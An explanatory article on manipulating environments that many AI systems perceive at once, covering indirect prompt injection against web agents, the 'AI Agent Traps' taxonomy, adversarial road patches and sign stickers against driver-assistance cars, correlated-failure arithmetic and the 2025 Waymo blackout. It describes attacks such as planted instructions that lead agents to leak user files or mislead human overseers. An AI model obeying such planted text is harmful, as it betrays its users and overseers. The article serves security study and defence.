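# Manipulating the shared environment that many deployed AI systems perceive at once

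## What it means for many AI systems to share an environment

Many separate AI systems now in use have a *shared environment*, meaning that they take input from the same physical or online surroundings. Thousands of car cameras capture the stop sign at a busy junction each week, and many of those cars run the same software. Thousands of AI assistants read a popular web page, such as a product listing or an encyclopedia article, when they look things up for their users. Someone who repaints the sign or edits the page changes what all of those systems receive, without breaking into any of them.

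Computer vision researchers study altered signs and lane markings, and language model security researchers study hostile web pages, emails and documents. Most of their experiments attack one system at a time. Working out how many systems a single alteration can mislead, and how much damage follows, requires some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

### Altering what a system reads

A *fleet* is a large number of deployed systems that run the same or nearly the same software, such as one company's driverless taxis. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as clicking, buying or running code, as well as producing text. Altered surroundings can mislead both fleets and agents, but in different ways.

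One route is the *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered, often in a way people overlook, so that a model misreads it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), explains that such an input stays similar to the original, by some measure of distance, while the model's output changes to one the attacker chose. A familiar example is a stop sign that a person still reads correctly but a classifier takes for a speed limit sign. The classifier makes this mistake because it misreads the image, not because it follows an instruction.

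In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in material that a model reads during its work, and the model may obey them as if its user had given them. The attack can work even when the model reads every word correctly. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the system does. Developers of such systems put their own instructions and the outside material into one prompt, and the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the whole prompt.

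In his title, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Engineers could fix that vulnerability because a database can enforce a separation between commands and data. A language model has no such separation, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early paper on indirect prompt injection, demonstrated it on a mock search engine built on GPT-4. *Vision-language models*, which take images and text together and answer in text, are vulnerable to both kinds of attack, since they can misread an image and can also treat written words in a scene as instructions.

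Someone who manipulates the environment has what Vassilev and colleagues call *resource control*, meaning control of an outside resource that a model takes in while it works. Access to a public wall or wiki can be enough. Breaking into a system requires access to the car's computer or the company's servers, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to ordinary cybersecurity.

Poisoning, in the strict sense, means tampering with the training data or training process, so that the model itself has the flaw wherever it is used. An altered sign acts on a finished model, and its effect stops when somebody cleans the sign. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a web page that models read today may become training data next year, and because security researchers also use "poisoning" for planting false documents in a collection that a finished model searches. Planting those documents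 doesn't change the model, so they count as part of the environment.

People also mislead their own assistants, for instance by persuading a chatbot to ignore its restrictions. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a direct prompting attack, with the jailbreak as its best-known form. The user is the attacker, and each attempt reaches only the session in which the user makes it. Hostile text on a public page reaches every agent that opens the page, and the user is normally a victim.

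### When one change affects many systems

One alteration can have a mass effect only if many systems perceive it, they respond to it in similar ways, and their responses do harm, either individually or combined. An altered sign on a farm track may fool every self-driving car that passes and still do very little damage in a year, because so few cars use the track.

The number of systems that encounter the cue depends on traffic. On the web, this means machine traffic, and human visitor numbers are a poor guide to it. A server can also recognise a visiting agent and show it a different page from the one people see. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026) describes this threat, drawing on work by Zychlinski. Timing also matters, because cars may arrive at a junction within minutes of each other, while agents may read a page over several months, which gives its owner time to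 notice the change and undo it.

Similar responses are easiest to see within a fleet, where systems running the same software meet the same cue. Systems from different manufacturers can also respond alike. *Model homogeneity*, also called monoculture, is similarity between deployed models that comes from shared code, data, design or supplier. Franklin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that agents with similar reward functions, training data or base architectures are likely to respond to the same stimulus in highly correlated ways. The strength of this argument depends on how similar models from different companies are when measured. The corresponding term for attacks is *transfer*, which means that an attack made for one model also works against another.

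Harm can arise in each system separately. If an agent obeys a planted instruction and sends its user's files to a stranger, that user is harmed whether or not other agents do the same, and the total harm is the sum of such losses. Other harm arises only from the combined effect of many systems. Franklin and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the study of social dilemmas, in which one person's litter does little damage but a whole population's litter ruins a place. Similarly, stopping when uncertain about a dark traffic light is a sensible precaution for one driverless car, but many cars doing so at once can block a city's streets. Stalled robotaxis did this in San Francisco during the blackout of December 2025, with no attacker involved.

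Since all of these conditions have to hold, a defender can work on any of them. Makers can train a model to resist altered inputs, but this changes only that model's response. An *infrastructure-level defence* is placed in the road, map, website, browser, index or registry, outside the model that reads it. A road crew that removes a false marking protects every car that would have encountered it, including cars whose makers have never heard of the problem.

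### How correlation changes the arithmetic

*Correlated failure* means that several systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Take N systems, each of which fails with probability p on a given occasion, and let r be the correlation between the failures of any two of them. At r = 0 the failure of one has no statistical bearing on the other; at r = 1 they always fail together. The average number of failures is Np, whatever the value of r. The variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, does depend on r:

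**Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]**

Each of the N systems contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, for a total of Np(1 − p). Each ordered pair of different systems adds a covariance of rp(1 − p), and there are N(N − 1) such pairs. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori give an equivalent expression in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* and describe how correlated models are used for failing storage nodes and for loans that default together.

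Suppose 1,000 systems each fail on 1% of occasions. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) then grows with r as follows.

| Correlation r | Average number of failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

If the 1,000 systems fail independently, the number that fail on any one occasion is almost always below 20. If r = 1, all of them fail on one occasion in a hundred and none fail on the rest. The average is 10 failures per occasion in both cases, so an operator who looked only at the average would see no difference.

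Even when the average correlation between failures is only 0.1, many cars can fail at once. Suppose there are ten fleets of 100 cars, and all the cars in a fleet fail together, independently of the other fleets. Most pairs of cars belong to different fleets and have no correlation, which brings the average over all pairs to almost exactly 0.1. No cars fail on about 90% of occasions, and at least 100 fail at once on the rest. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general formula, in which the correlation may differ from pair to pair but only the average affects the variance.

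The variance doesn't fully determine the distribution of failures, though. Hisakado and colleagues also treat the beta-binomial distribution, in which the probability of failure varies from one occasion to the next, as it would if some inputs were harder than others. With the same 1% average and the same correlation of 0.1, it gives no failures on about 65% of occasions and more than 100 failures on roughly one in forty. Knowing p and r is therefore enough to expect bad days, but not to predict exactly how often they will come or how bad they will be.

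If each failure does the same amount of harm wherever it occurs, correlation concentrates the harm in fewer events without changing the expected total. But if serious harm begins only above some number of simultaneous failures, correlation can cause damage that would otherwise hardly ever occur. For example, a city might be able to cope with at most 50 stalled cars. If 1,000 cars fail independently, with an average of ten failures, the count essentially never reaches 50. With the ten fleets, it passes 50 nearly one time in ten.

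Assuming that systems fail independently is also a poor default, even when different makers built them separately. In an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986, 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without consulting one another, and their programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding systems in place of the programmers. They took 48 programs that had passed a screening test, ran each on a million random inputs, and found 429 inputs on which two or more failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The programs were written in three programming languages by several companies' models, yet the failures clustered in a few recurring bugs, many of which the researchers trace to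 hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Diversity did help substantially in that experiment. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. Programs that compute a missile-launch decision are quite different from cars and web agents, so the figures don't carry over. The mechanism behind shared failures plausibly does: an input that is ambiguous for one system is often ambiguous for others, because the difficulty lies in the input.

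Ron and colleagues drew their inputs at random, whereas an attacker chooses them. Everyday inputs include easy ones that almost no system fails on and a few hard ones that many fail on, and the 1% in the example is an average over both. When failures coincide because the same inputs are hard for many systems, a positive r is evidence that such inputs exist. An attacker can look for one of them, or make one that would never occur under everyday conditions. The attacker therefore raises p, in addition to any correlation that already existed.

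The effect on the totals is larger than anything in the table. If 60% of the 1,000 systems fail on the chosen input, the average number of failures rises from 10 to 600. Correlation matters much less in this case. Even if the systems responded to that input independently, the standard deviation would be only about 15, and the attacker could count on several hundred failures. In a mixed population, how high p can go depends on how well the attack transfers between systems. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time against one fleet with a third of the traffic, and 5% of the time against everything else, has an average success rate of about 23%.

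Published experiments usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the attack had its intended effect under the study's own definition. This rate does not always equal p. Repeated trials on one model in one laboratory don't capture the variety of weather, viewing angles, user requests and software versions across a deployed population. Studies also define success differently. In WASP, a benchmark for web agents that Franklin and colleagues cite, planted instructions at least partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but the agents carried out the attacker's whole goal much less often. Which rate to use as p depends on whether partial diversion already does harm.

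### The taxonomy in *AI Agent Traps*

Franklin and colleagues have developed what they call the first known systematic framework for this problem as it affects agents on the web. They posted it to the Social Science Research Network, a research repository, on 28 March 2026. They define an agent trap as content in a web page or other digital resource engineered to misdirect or exploit an agent that interacts with it. They compare protecting agents from these traps to making sure that autonomous vehicles can recognise and reject tampered road signs. The paper classifies traps by the part of the agent's operation they target and outlines possible defences more briefly.

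| Class of trap | Target | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Material that software parses and people do not see carries instructions |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted wording or framing pulls the agent's conclusion one way, with no open command |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False or misleading entries wait in documents, memories or examples that the agent draws on |
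| Behavioural control | Action | Explicit commands redirect what the agent does, for example towards leaking private data |
| Systemic | Many agents together | Inputs exploit the way a group of agents behaves or combines information |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | The agent's output wears down or misleads the person who approves its work |

The evidence for these classes is uneven. For content injection, the paper cites Verma and Yadav, who planted instructions in 280 static web pages and found that 15% to 29% of the resulting summaries changed, depending on the model. For semantic manipulation, Ben-Zion and colleagues found that shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories. Reported success rates for extracting private data range from averages of around 20% in simulated banking tasks to more than 80% across five agents in another study, which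 suggests that the test set-up matters a good deal. According to the paper, traps aimed at the human overseer remain largely unexplored.

The line that matters most for mass effects runs between systemic traps and most of the rest. Content injection, semantic manipulation, cognitive state and behavioural control traps all work on an agent in isolation. Systemic traps exploit the predictable behaviour of several agents in the same surroundings, and Franklin and colleagues distinguish five kinds:

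- A *congestion trap* sends many similar agents after the same scarce resource at the same moment.
- An *interdependence cascade* starts with one false signal, to which some agents react; others react to them, and the movement feeds itself. The model here is the "flash crash" of 2010, when one large automated sell order set off a spiral among high-speed trading programs.
- *Tacit collusion* uses a public signal to bring pricing agents into step, so that they keep prices high without exchanging a message.
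- A *compositional fragment trap* scatters harmless-looking pieces across several sources, and the pieces become harmful when cooperating agents put them together.
- In a *Sybil attack* one actor poses as many independent agents and so sways a group's decision.

The division between single-agent and systemic traps doesn't match the conditions for a mass effect. An instruction planted on a heavily visited page counts as a single-agent trap in the taxonomy, but it can harm thousands of users individually if enough agents visit the page and obey. Some systemic traps, unlike congestion, depend little on agents responding alike. A fragment trap depends on agents pooling what they have read, so it could work on a small team of quite different models.

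It is less clear than the table suggests how real systemic traps are at present. Franklin and colleagues describe systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as "a more theoretical attack surface" that they expect to emerge as economies of agents grow, and they call fragment traps even more hypothetical. But Franklin made a stronger claim on X, writing that "every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks", according to The Decoder's article *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*.

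The two statements are compatible only if "proof of concept" is read broadly. The flash crash involved an older kind of trading program and no trap. Gu and colleagues showed a single hostile image spreading from agent to agent through almost all of a large population, but only in an experiment. The closest physical demonstration comes from navigation apps, where researchers have shown that fake users can submit false traffic data and send real drivers into one bottleneck. For language-model agents that act on the open web, the paper's better-tested evidence concerns traps that work on one agent at a time. Any estimate of these traps' mass effect has to be based on how many agents are exposed and how similarly they respond.

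## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 and the stalled robotaxis

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off electricity to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had hundreds of driverless cars in the area. By early evening many were stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and Waymo suspended its service until the next day. The blackout was an accident, but it affected a whole fleet through the surroundings that the cars perceive, and later inquiries produced fairly detailed figures.

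### From a dark signal to a blocked street

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, so it halts and then takes its turn. Occasionally it also asks a remote assistant, a person working for the company, to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, according to its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage. They had worked in smaller outages.

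Waymo (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises paid robotaxi rides in the state, gives the fullest timeline. Some traffic signals were out by noon, and for the first few hours the cars handled them without notable difficulty. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume. The assistants took longer to reply, and some cars stayed at the junction until they got an answer. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended rides and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

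It isn't obvious why the spike came so late. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported that the utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, put the peak of the outage at around 3 pm. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the scale of the blackout and the system's caution at dark junctions had combined as the outage continued into the evening. Nightfall, rain and heavier traffic may also have made junctions harder to judge, but Waymo's filing doesn't separate these causes.

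Mission Local (2025) reported groups of two to five stopped robotaxis at different corners with their hazard lights on. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a jam could mean releasing particular cars first. Smith suggests that this is difficult for a company whose system treats each car as independent.

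Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", or about two per car. The regulator defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and someone had to retrieve the car in the rest. Several later accounts, including one from the county transportation authority, mistook the number of stops for the number of cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

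Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Dividing the stops by the crossings wouldn't give a failure rate, because a car that waited and then drove on may appear in both figures. Waymo adds that ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour, rather than dark signals, caused some of the stops.

### Why this was overload

The cars had correctly recognised that the lights were out. If they had all misread a dark light in the same way, they would have failed at the first dark junctions at midday as readily as at 6 pm. By Waymo's account, they coped for hours with the same software and the same rule, until they sent more requests than the assistants could promptly answer. All the requests went to the same group of people, though each was reasonable on its own, since asking normally takes little time and a wrong decision to cross could kill someone.

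A hypothetical example shows how abruptly such a system can fail. Suppose 40 assistants each need one minute per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If the cars send 30 requests a minute, hardly any cars wait. If they send 50, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes. In practice, a waiting car sends no new requests, which slows the growth, though cars stuck behind it may start sending their own.

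Waymo had about 70 remote operators for roughly 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That is one for every 43 cars, which can be enough on a normal day, when cars need help at different times. The r = 0 row of the earlier table assumes this kind of independence, but a power cut can make many cars need help at once.

Other services with limited staff were also overwhelmed. A passenger whose car had stopped a minute from his destination said he tried customer support for about three minutes before giving up and walking home (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

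Waymo is the only source for the claim that the early hours went smoothly, and the city's evidence complicates it. The first fire crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo car blocking traffic there. Dispatchers began calling the hotline at around 3 pm. A few early stoppages are compatible with an overload later in the day, and some may have had other causes, but the cars evidently had some trouble before the spike.

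One way to tell overload from a shared misreading is to ask whether a car alone on the road would have failed in the same way. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A car could make either mistake with no other Waymo nearby. In the blackout, a lone car would probably have received its answer promptly and driven on.

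Part of this fits a standard model in game theory, the congestion game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. Each player chooses among several resources, and how useful each one is depends on how many others use it. The congestion traps that Franklin and colleagues describe exploit this dependence. Unlike players in the model, who can switch to a less crowded resource, a Waymo car that needed confirmation had only one queue to join.

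The flash crash of 6 May 2010 had a stronger feedback loop. According to a joint report by two US financial regulators, a trader used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace tied to recent trading volume and regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the trader's program sold faster. The shared resource that ran short was willing buyers. In San Francisco, the trigger came from outside, and the cars affected one another mainly by taking up road space.

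The two systems also recovered differently. A five-second halt in futures trading gave buyers time to return, and prices steadied, but halting a robotaxi service leaves the cars in the street. The city received most of its reports of blocked roads between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides.

An attacker could therefore make a fleet fail by making enough cars unsure at the same time, even if no car misreads anything. Tests of one car's perception would not reveal this weakness.

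### Whether Waymo should have been ready

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Koopman and Waymo largely agree on the mechanism, but Waymo described "a novel challenge" in its filing, while Koopman wrote that the failure was entirely foreseeable.

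Koopman's argument is stronger. Power cuts are common enough in California, the confirmation rule was Waymo's own, and the company knew how many assistants it had. The advice to suspend earlier is harder to assess. A suspension takes hours to clear the streets, so to prevent the worst it would have had to come well before 5 pm, when, by Waymo's account, the cars were still handling the outage. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the March hearing that the company did not cancel trips at once because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations.

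Smith mainly objects to the design of the car. Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without a human taking over. Smith argues that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it waits for help in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop. If cars could pull over before asking for help, a long queue of requests would delay passengers but not block traffic. At a crowded junction there may be nowhere to pull over, so better design could reduce the obstruction but probably not remove it.

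Before Waymo explained the cause, Smith also guessed, among other things, that the company might be bad at sorting and assigning requests, which could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo later described a backlog, which is consistent with this guess but does not prove it.

Waymo's fix mainly reduces the number of requests for remote help. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, so that every car there can cross dark junctions with fewer checks. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. These changes should help in another power cut, but they would help much less after an earthquake, when cars might need assistance with rubble, closed roads and crowds. Smith points out that remote help could not have reached the cars if the mobile networks had also failed.

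Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want operators to face additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to LexisNexis' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*. Fleet size matters because a bigger fleet sends more requests in a crisis, so the company would need to expand its staff to handle them or change the rule.

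### What the city and the regulator established in 2026

At the commission's conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios: *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later the company voluntarily disclosed the figures but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future.

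San Francisco responded in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments. Officials identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked city buses or trams, delaying one by 41 minutes. A disabled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire.

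The city cautions that its staff kept these records to run emergency services, and that it can be hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut. Officials think the numbers are too low because crews had more urgent work than writing reports. Waymo knows of two occasions on which first responders moved its cars by hand, while the city documented at least four.

City supervisors questioned Waymo on 2 March. The company apologised but declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had per car in operation, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Without those figures, nobody outside Waymo can work out how close the system runs to its limit on an ordinary day. A 2024 state law required robotaxi operators to have a phone line by 1 July 2026 on which first responders can reach a human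 within 30 seconds.

San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. State staff have so far addressed the issue more narrowly. In May they asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August they approved its expansion into more of California, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had protested the expansion, citing the blackout and the risk that stopped cars would block its trolley tracks. Staff ruled the objection outside the scope of that decision and left wider policy to the rulemaking in which San Francisco had made its requests.

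### Later stoppages

A later failure in Wuhan, China, stranded passengers for longer than the San Francisco blackout did. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the city's roads. Some stopped on elevated highways, and one passenger's 20-minute journey took nearly two hours, according to Wang (2026) in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Police suspected a system failure, and a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication with the company's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software.

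If Zhu is right, the Wuhan cars lost their connection altogether, so hiring more assistants would not have helped. In San Francisco, Waymo's assistants were still answering, but too slowly. A commentary on the Chinese site Ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), treats the lost connection as established and says it triggered a safety rule that made the cars stop where they were. But Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause when service resumed in some outlying districts, according to FintecDaily's September report, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

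China's government reacted more forcefully than California's. Within weeks it suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*), and it resumed issuing them by July. A mandatory national standard, in final draft since June, would require a car to carry out a reasonable manoeuvre on its own when communications are unstable or remote help fails. This is close to what Smith wanted from Waymo.

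San Francisco has had two smaller episodes since. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Waymo blamed the congestion. On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets and several cars stalled. This time Waymo had tracked the storm, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused service at around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. This response was much closer to the early suspension Koopman had called for, although a storm, unlike a substation fire, gives a company time to prepare.

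## Altered lane markings and traffic signs

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars correctly recognised that the traffic lights were dark. Security researchers have spent most of a decade studying a different failure, in which somebody alters a road marking or sign and the car misreads it. Most of their experiments involved a single car, or a research model that no car on sale uses. Comparisons between manufacturers are recent, and they are the most relevant to effects on many cars at once, because every make of car on a road passes the same signs.

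### Stickers that a Tesla mistook for a lane

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests that Keen Security Lab, a security research team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, ran on a Tesla Model S and its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. The team first tried to hide a real lane line from the car. Patches around the line did hide it, but the researchers thought that a driver would notice even the smallest version. They concluded that Autopilot's lane recognition was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken or partly covered lines.

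Tencent Keen Security Lab next tested whether a system that recognised faint lines so readily would also accept false ones. The team stuck a few small markers on the ground at a junction, in an area without lane lines. With automatic steering on, the car took the markers for a continuation of its lane and drove into the oncoming lane. The lab traced the error to the car's reliance on camera-based lane recognition alone. Software able to detect that the false lane led into oncoming traffic could have ignored it.

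Tesla did not dispute that the car had followed the stickers, but replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be prepared to do so. That answer depends on a driver who is watching and reacts in time, so it would not apply to a driverless car.

Schrader (2019), in *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*, pointed out that Tencent was also developing its own self-driving systems, which gave it an extra incentive to find faults in a competitor's. But *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021), a peer-reviewed follow-up with Keen researchers among its authors, repeated the finding, using very unobtrusive markings to create a false lane for a Model S.

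### The Dirty Road Patch

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) counted an attack as successful only if it pushed the car out of its lane in less than 2.5 seconds, which they took as the average time an attentive driver needs to react to a hazard. To leave its lane, the car had to move 0.735 metres sideways on a highway and 0.285 metres on a local road.

Researchers tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people can install in ordinary cars. OpenPilot uses a neural network to find the lane lines in each camera frame, plans a path down the middle of the lane, and steers along it. It limits how far the wheel can turn at each step, so one misread frame can shift the car by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph before the next frame arrives. An attack therefore has to mislead the network over many frames in a row, while the car's movement keeps changing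 the camera's view.

The researchers used full knowledge of OpenPilot's software to design a road patch that looks like a dirty repair and leaves the real lane lines visible. In 80 scenarios based on recordings of real drives, more than 97.5% of the attacks succeeded, in about 0.9 seconds on average. If OpenPilot behaves this way on a real road, an attentive driver would usually react too late.

Every attack succeeded when the patch was 36 metres long, but only 66% did when it was 12 metres long. The team also tried plain painted lines, as a stronger version of Keen's stickers. Over the same 12 metres, the lines succeeded in 2.5% of cases. Simple false markings may therefore have little effect where a road already has proper lane lines, which Keen's junction lacked.

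Sato and colleagues never tested the complete attack, with a real car driving over a real patch. They tested its stages separately:

- For the 80 scenarios, they added the patch to the recorded images digitally.
- They printed a model road at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's own camera at it. The software chose to steer 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° they had predicted.
- In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.
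- On a real road, they fed a recorded attack directly into the software of a Toyota Camry, with no patch on the ground. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs.

The Camry's collision warning sounded in five of those runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency braking never engaged. These results make the whole chain plausible, though small errors at each stage could add up on a real road. A later simulation study, *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), found OpenPilot still highly vulnerable to adversarial patches.

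The evidence that such a patch would affect other systems is much weaker. Sato and colleagues could not test Tesla's or General Motors' lane-keeping software because neither is open source, so they instead tested three versions of OpenPilot with quite different neural networks. Patches succeeded at least 90% of the time against the version they were made for, but only 63% of the time on average against the others.

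Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, compared four kinds of lane detector. With full access to each detector's internals, they made patches that cut the accuracy of one from 94% to 51% and that of another from 87% to 36%. When they could only submit images and observe the output, accuracy fell much less, to 87% and 83%. Much of the attack's effect therefore depended on knowledge of the detector's internals, which an attacker would rarely have for every car on a road. Because they made a separate patch for each detector, the figures don't measure whether a patch made for one detector would work on another.

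### What the stop-sign experiments were taken to prove

Eykholt and colleagues were the first to study how robust traffic-sign classifiers are, according to *The Outline of Deception* (2025). They made the classifier misread traffic signs by putting printed black-and-white stickers on them.

Wang, Xie and colleagues reviewed the field in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) and listed no test on a commercial vehicle of the sticker method that Dawn Song and her colleagues used on stop signs. Journalists nonetheless often described the method as an attack on cars. CNET's headline in 2017 was "It is surprisingly easy to bamboozle a self-driving car". In 2019, MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* reported that Song had used stickers "to trick a self-driving car" into reading a stop sign as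 a 45 mph speed limit.

A classifier only identifies the sign in a picture that already shows one, while a car's software also has to find the sign in a busy scene, follow it from frame to frame and decide what to do. An attack can therefore succeed at an early stage without changing how the car behaves. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier finding that attacks which made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time could still fail to affect the complete driving system. Early experiments showed that a physical sticker can fool a sign-reading network, but whether it would fool a car remained an open question for several years.

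### Tests on four cars on sale

Wang and colleagues tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they borrowed or rented. They don't say which four, but they list five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, with one able to recognise both. This gave five pairings of car and sign.

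All the attacks tried to hide a sign, meaning that the car's display would fail to show it when the driver needed it. The researchers chose the three published methods that had already hidden signs, in physical tests, from models other than the one they were made for. They did not know what software the cars ran, so they designed stickers using two research detectors and hoped the stickers would also work on the cars. They tested 30 combinations of three methods, two detectors and five pairings, and drove past each altered sign three times.

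| Method | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---:|---:|
| RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (Zhao and colleagues) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (Jia and colleagues) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average or total | 51.6% | 2 of 30 |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers had no effect on any run, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. FTE had the highest reported success rate, and its inventors had used it successfully on an unnamed commercial vehicle, but it fooled none of these four vehicles.

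The other two combinations hid the sign on all three runs. Both involved the stop sign and the car that could recognize both types of sign. That car, from a leading brand, was easier to fool than the research models had been, since one of the successful methods had a transfer rate below 20% in its original paper. Wang and colleagues speculate that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or may be using an older network because new designs take years to reach the road. The same stickers never hid the stop sign from the other car that could recognize one.

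Three runs are too few to establish any individual success rate precisely. At the usual 95% confidence level, an attack that works in all three could still have a true success rate as low as about 37%, and one that fails in all three could have a rate as high as 63%. The researchers acknowledge that more runs would have taken so long that the light would have changed. They also had to rebuild the three attack methods because nobody had published the code. A poor reconstruction would make an attack look weaker, but their versions performed about as well as the originals, or better, on research detectors.

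Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate seems high because it includes the total sales of all five candidate brands, although they tested only one model from each of four. Different models of one brand may use different cameras and software.

### Why a fake sign is easier than a hidden one

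When Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation, they found that most of the cars keep a detected sign in memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there and cleared it from memory only after passing the spot. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

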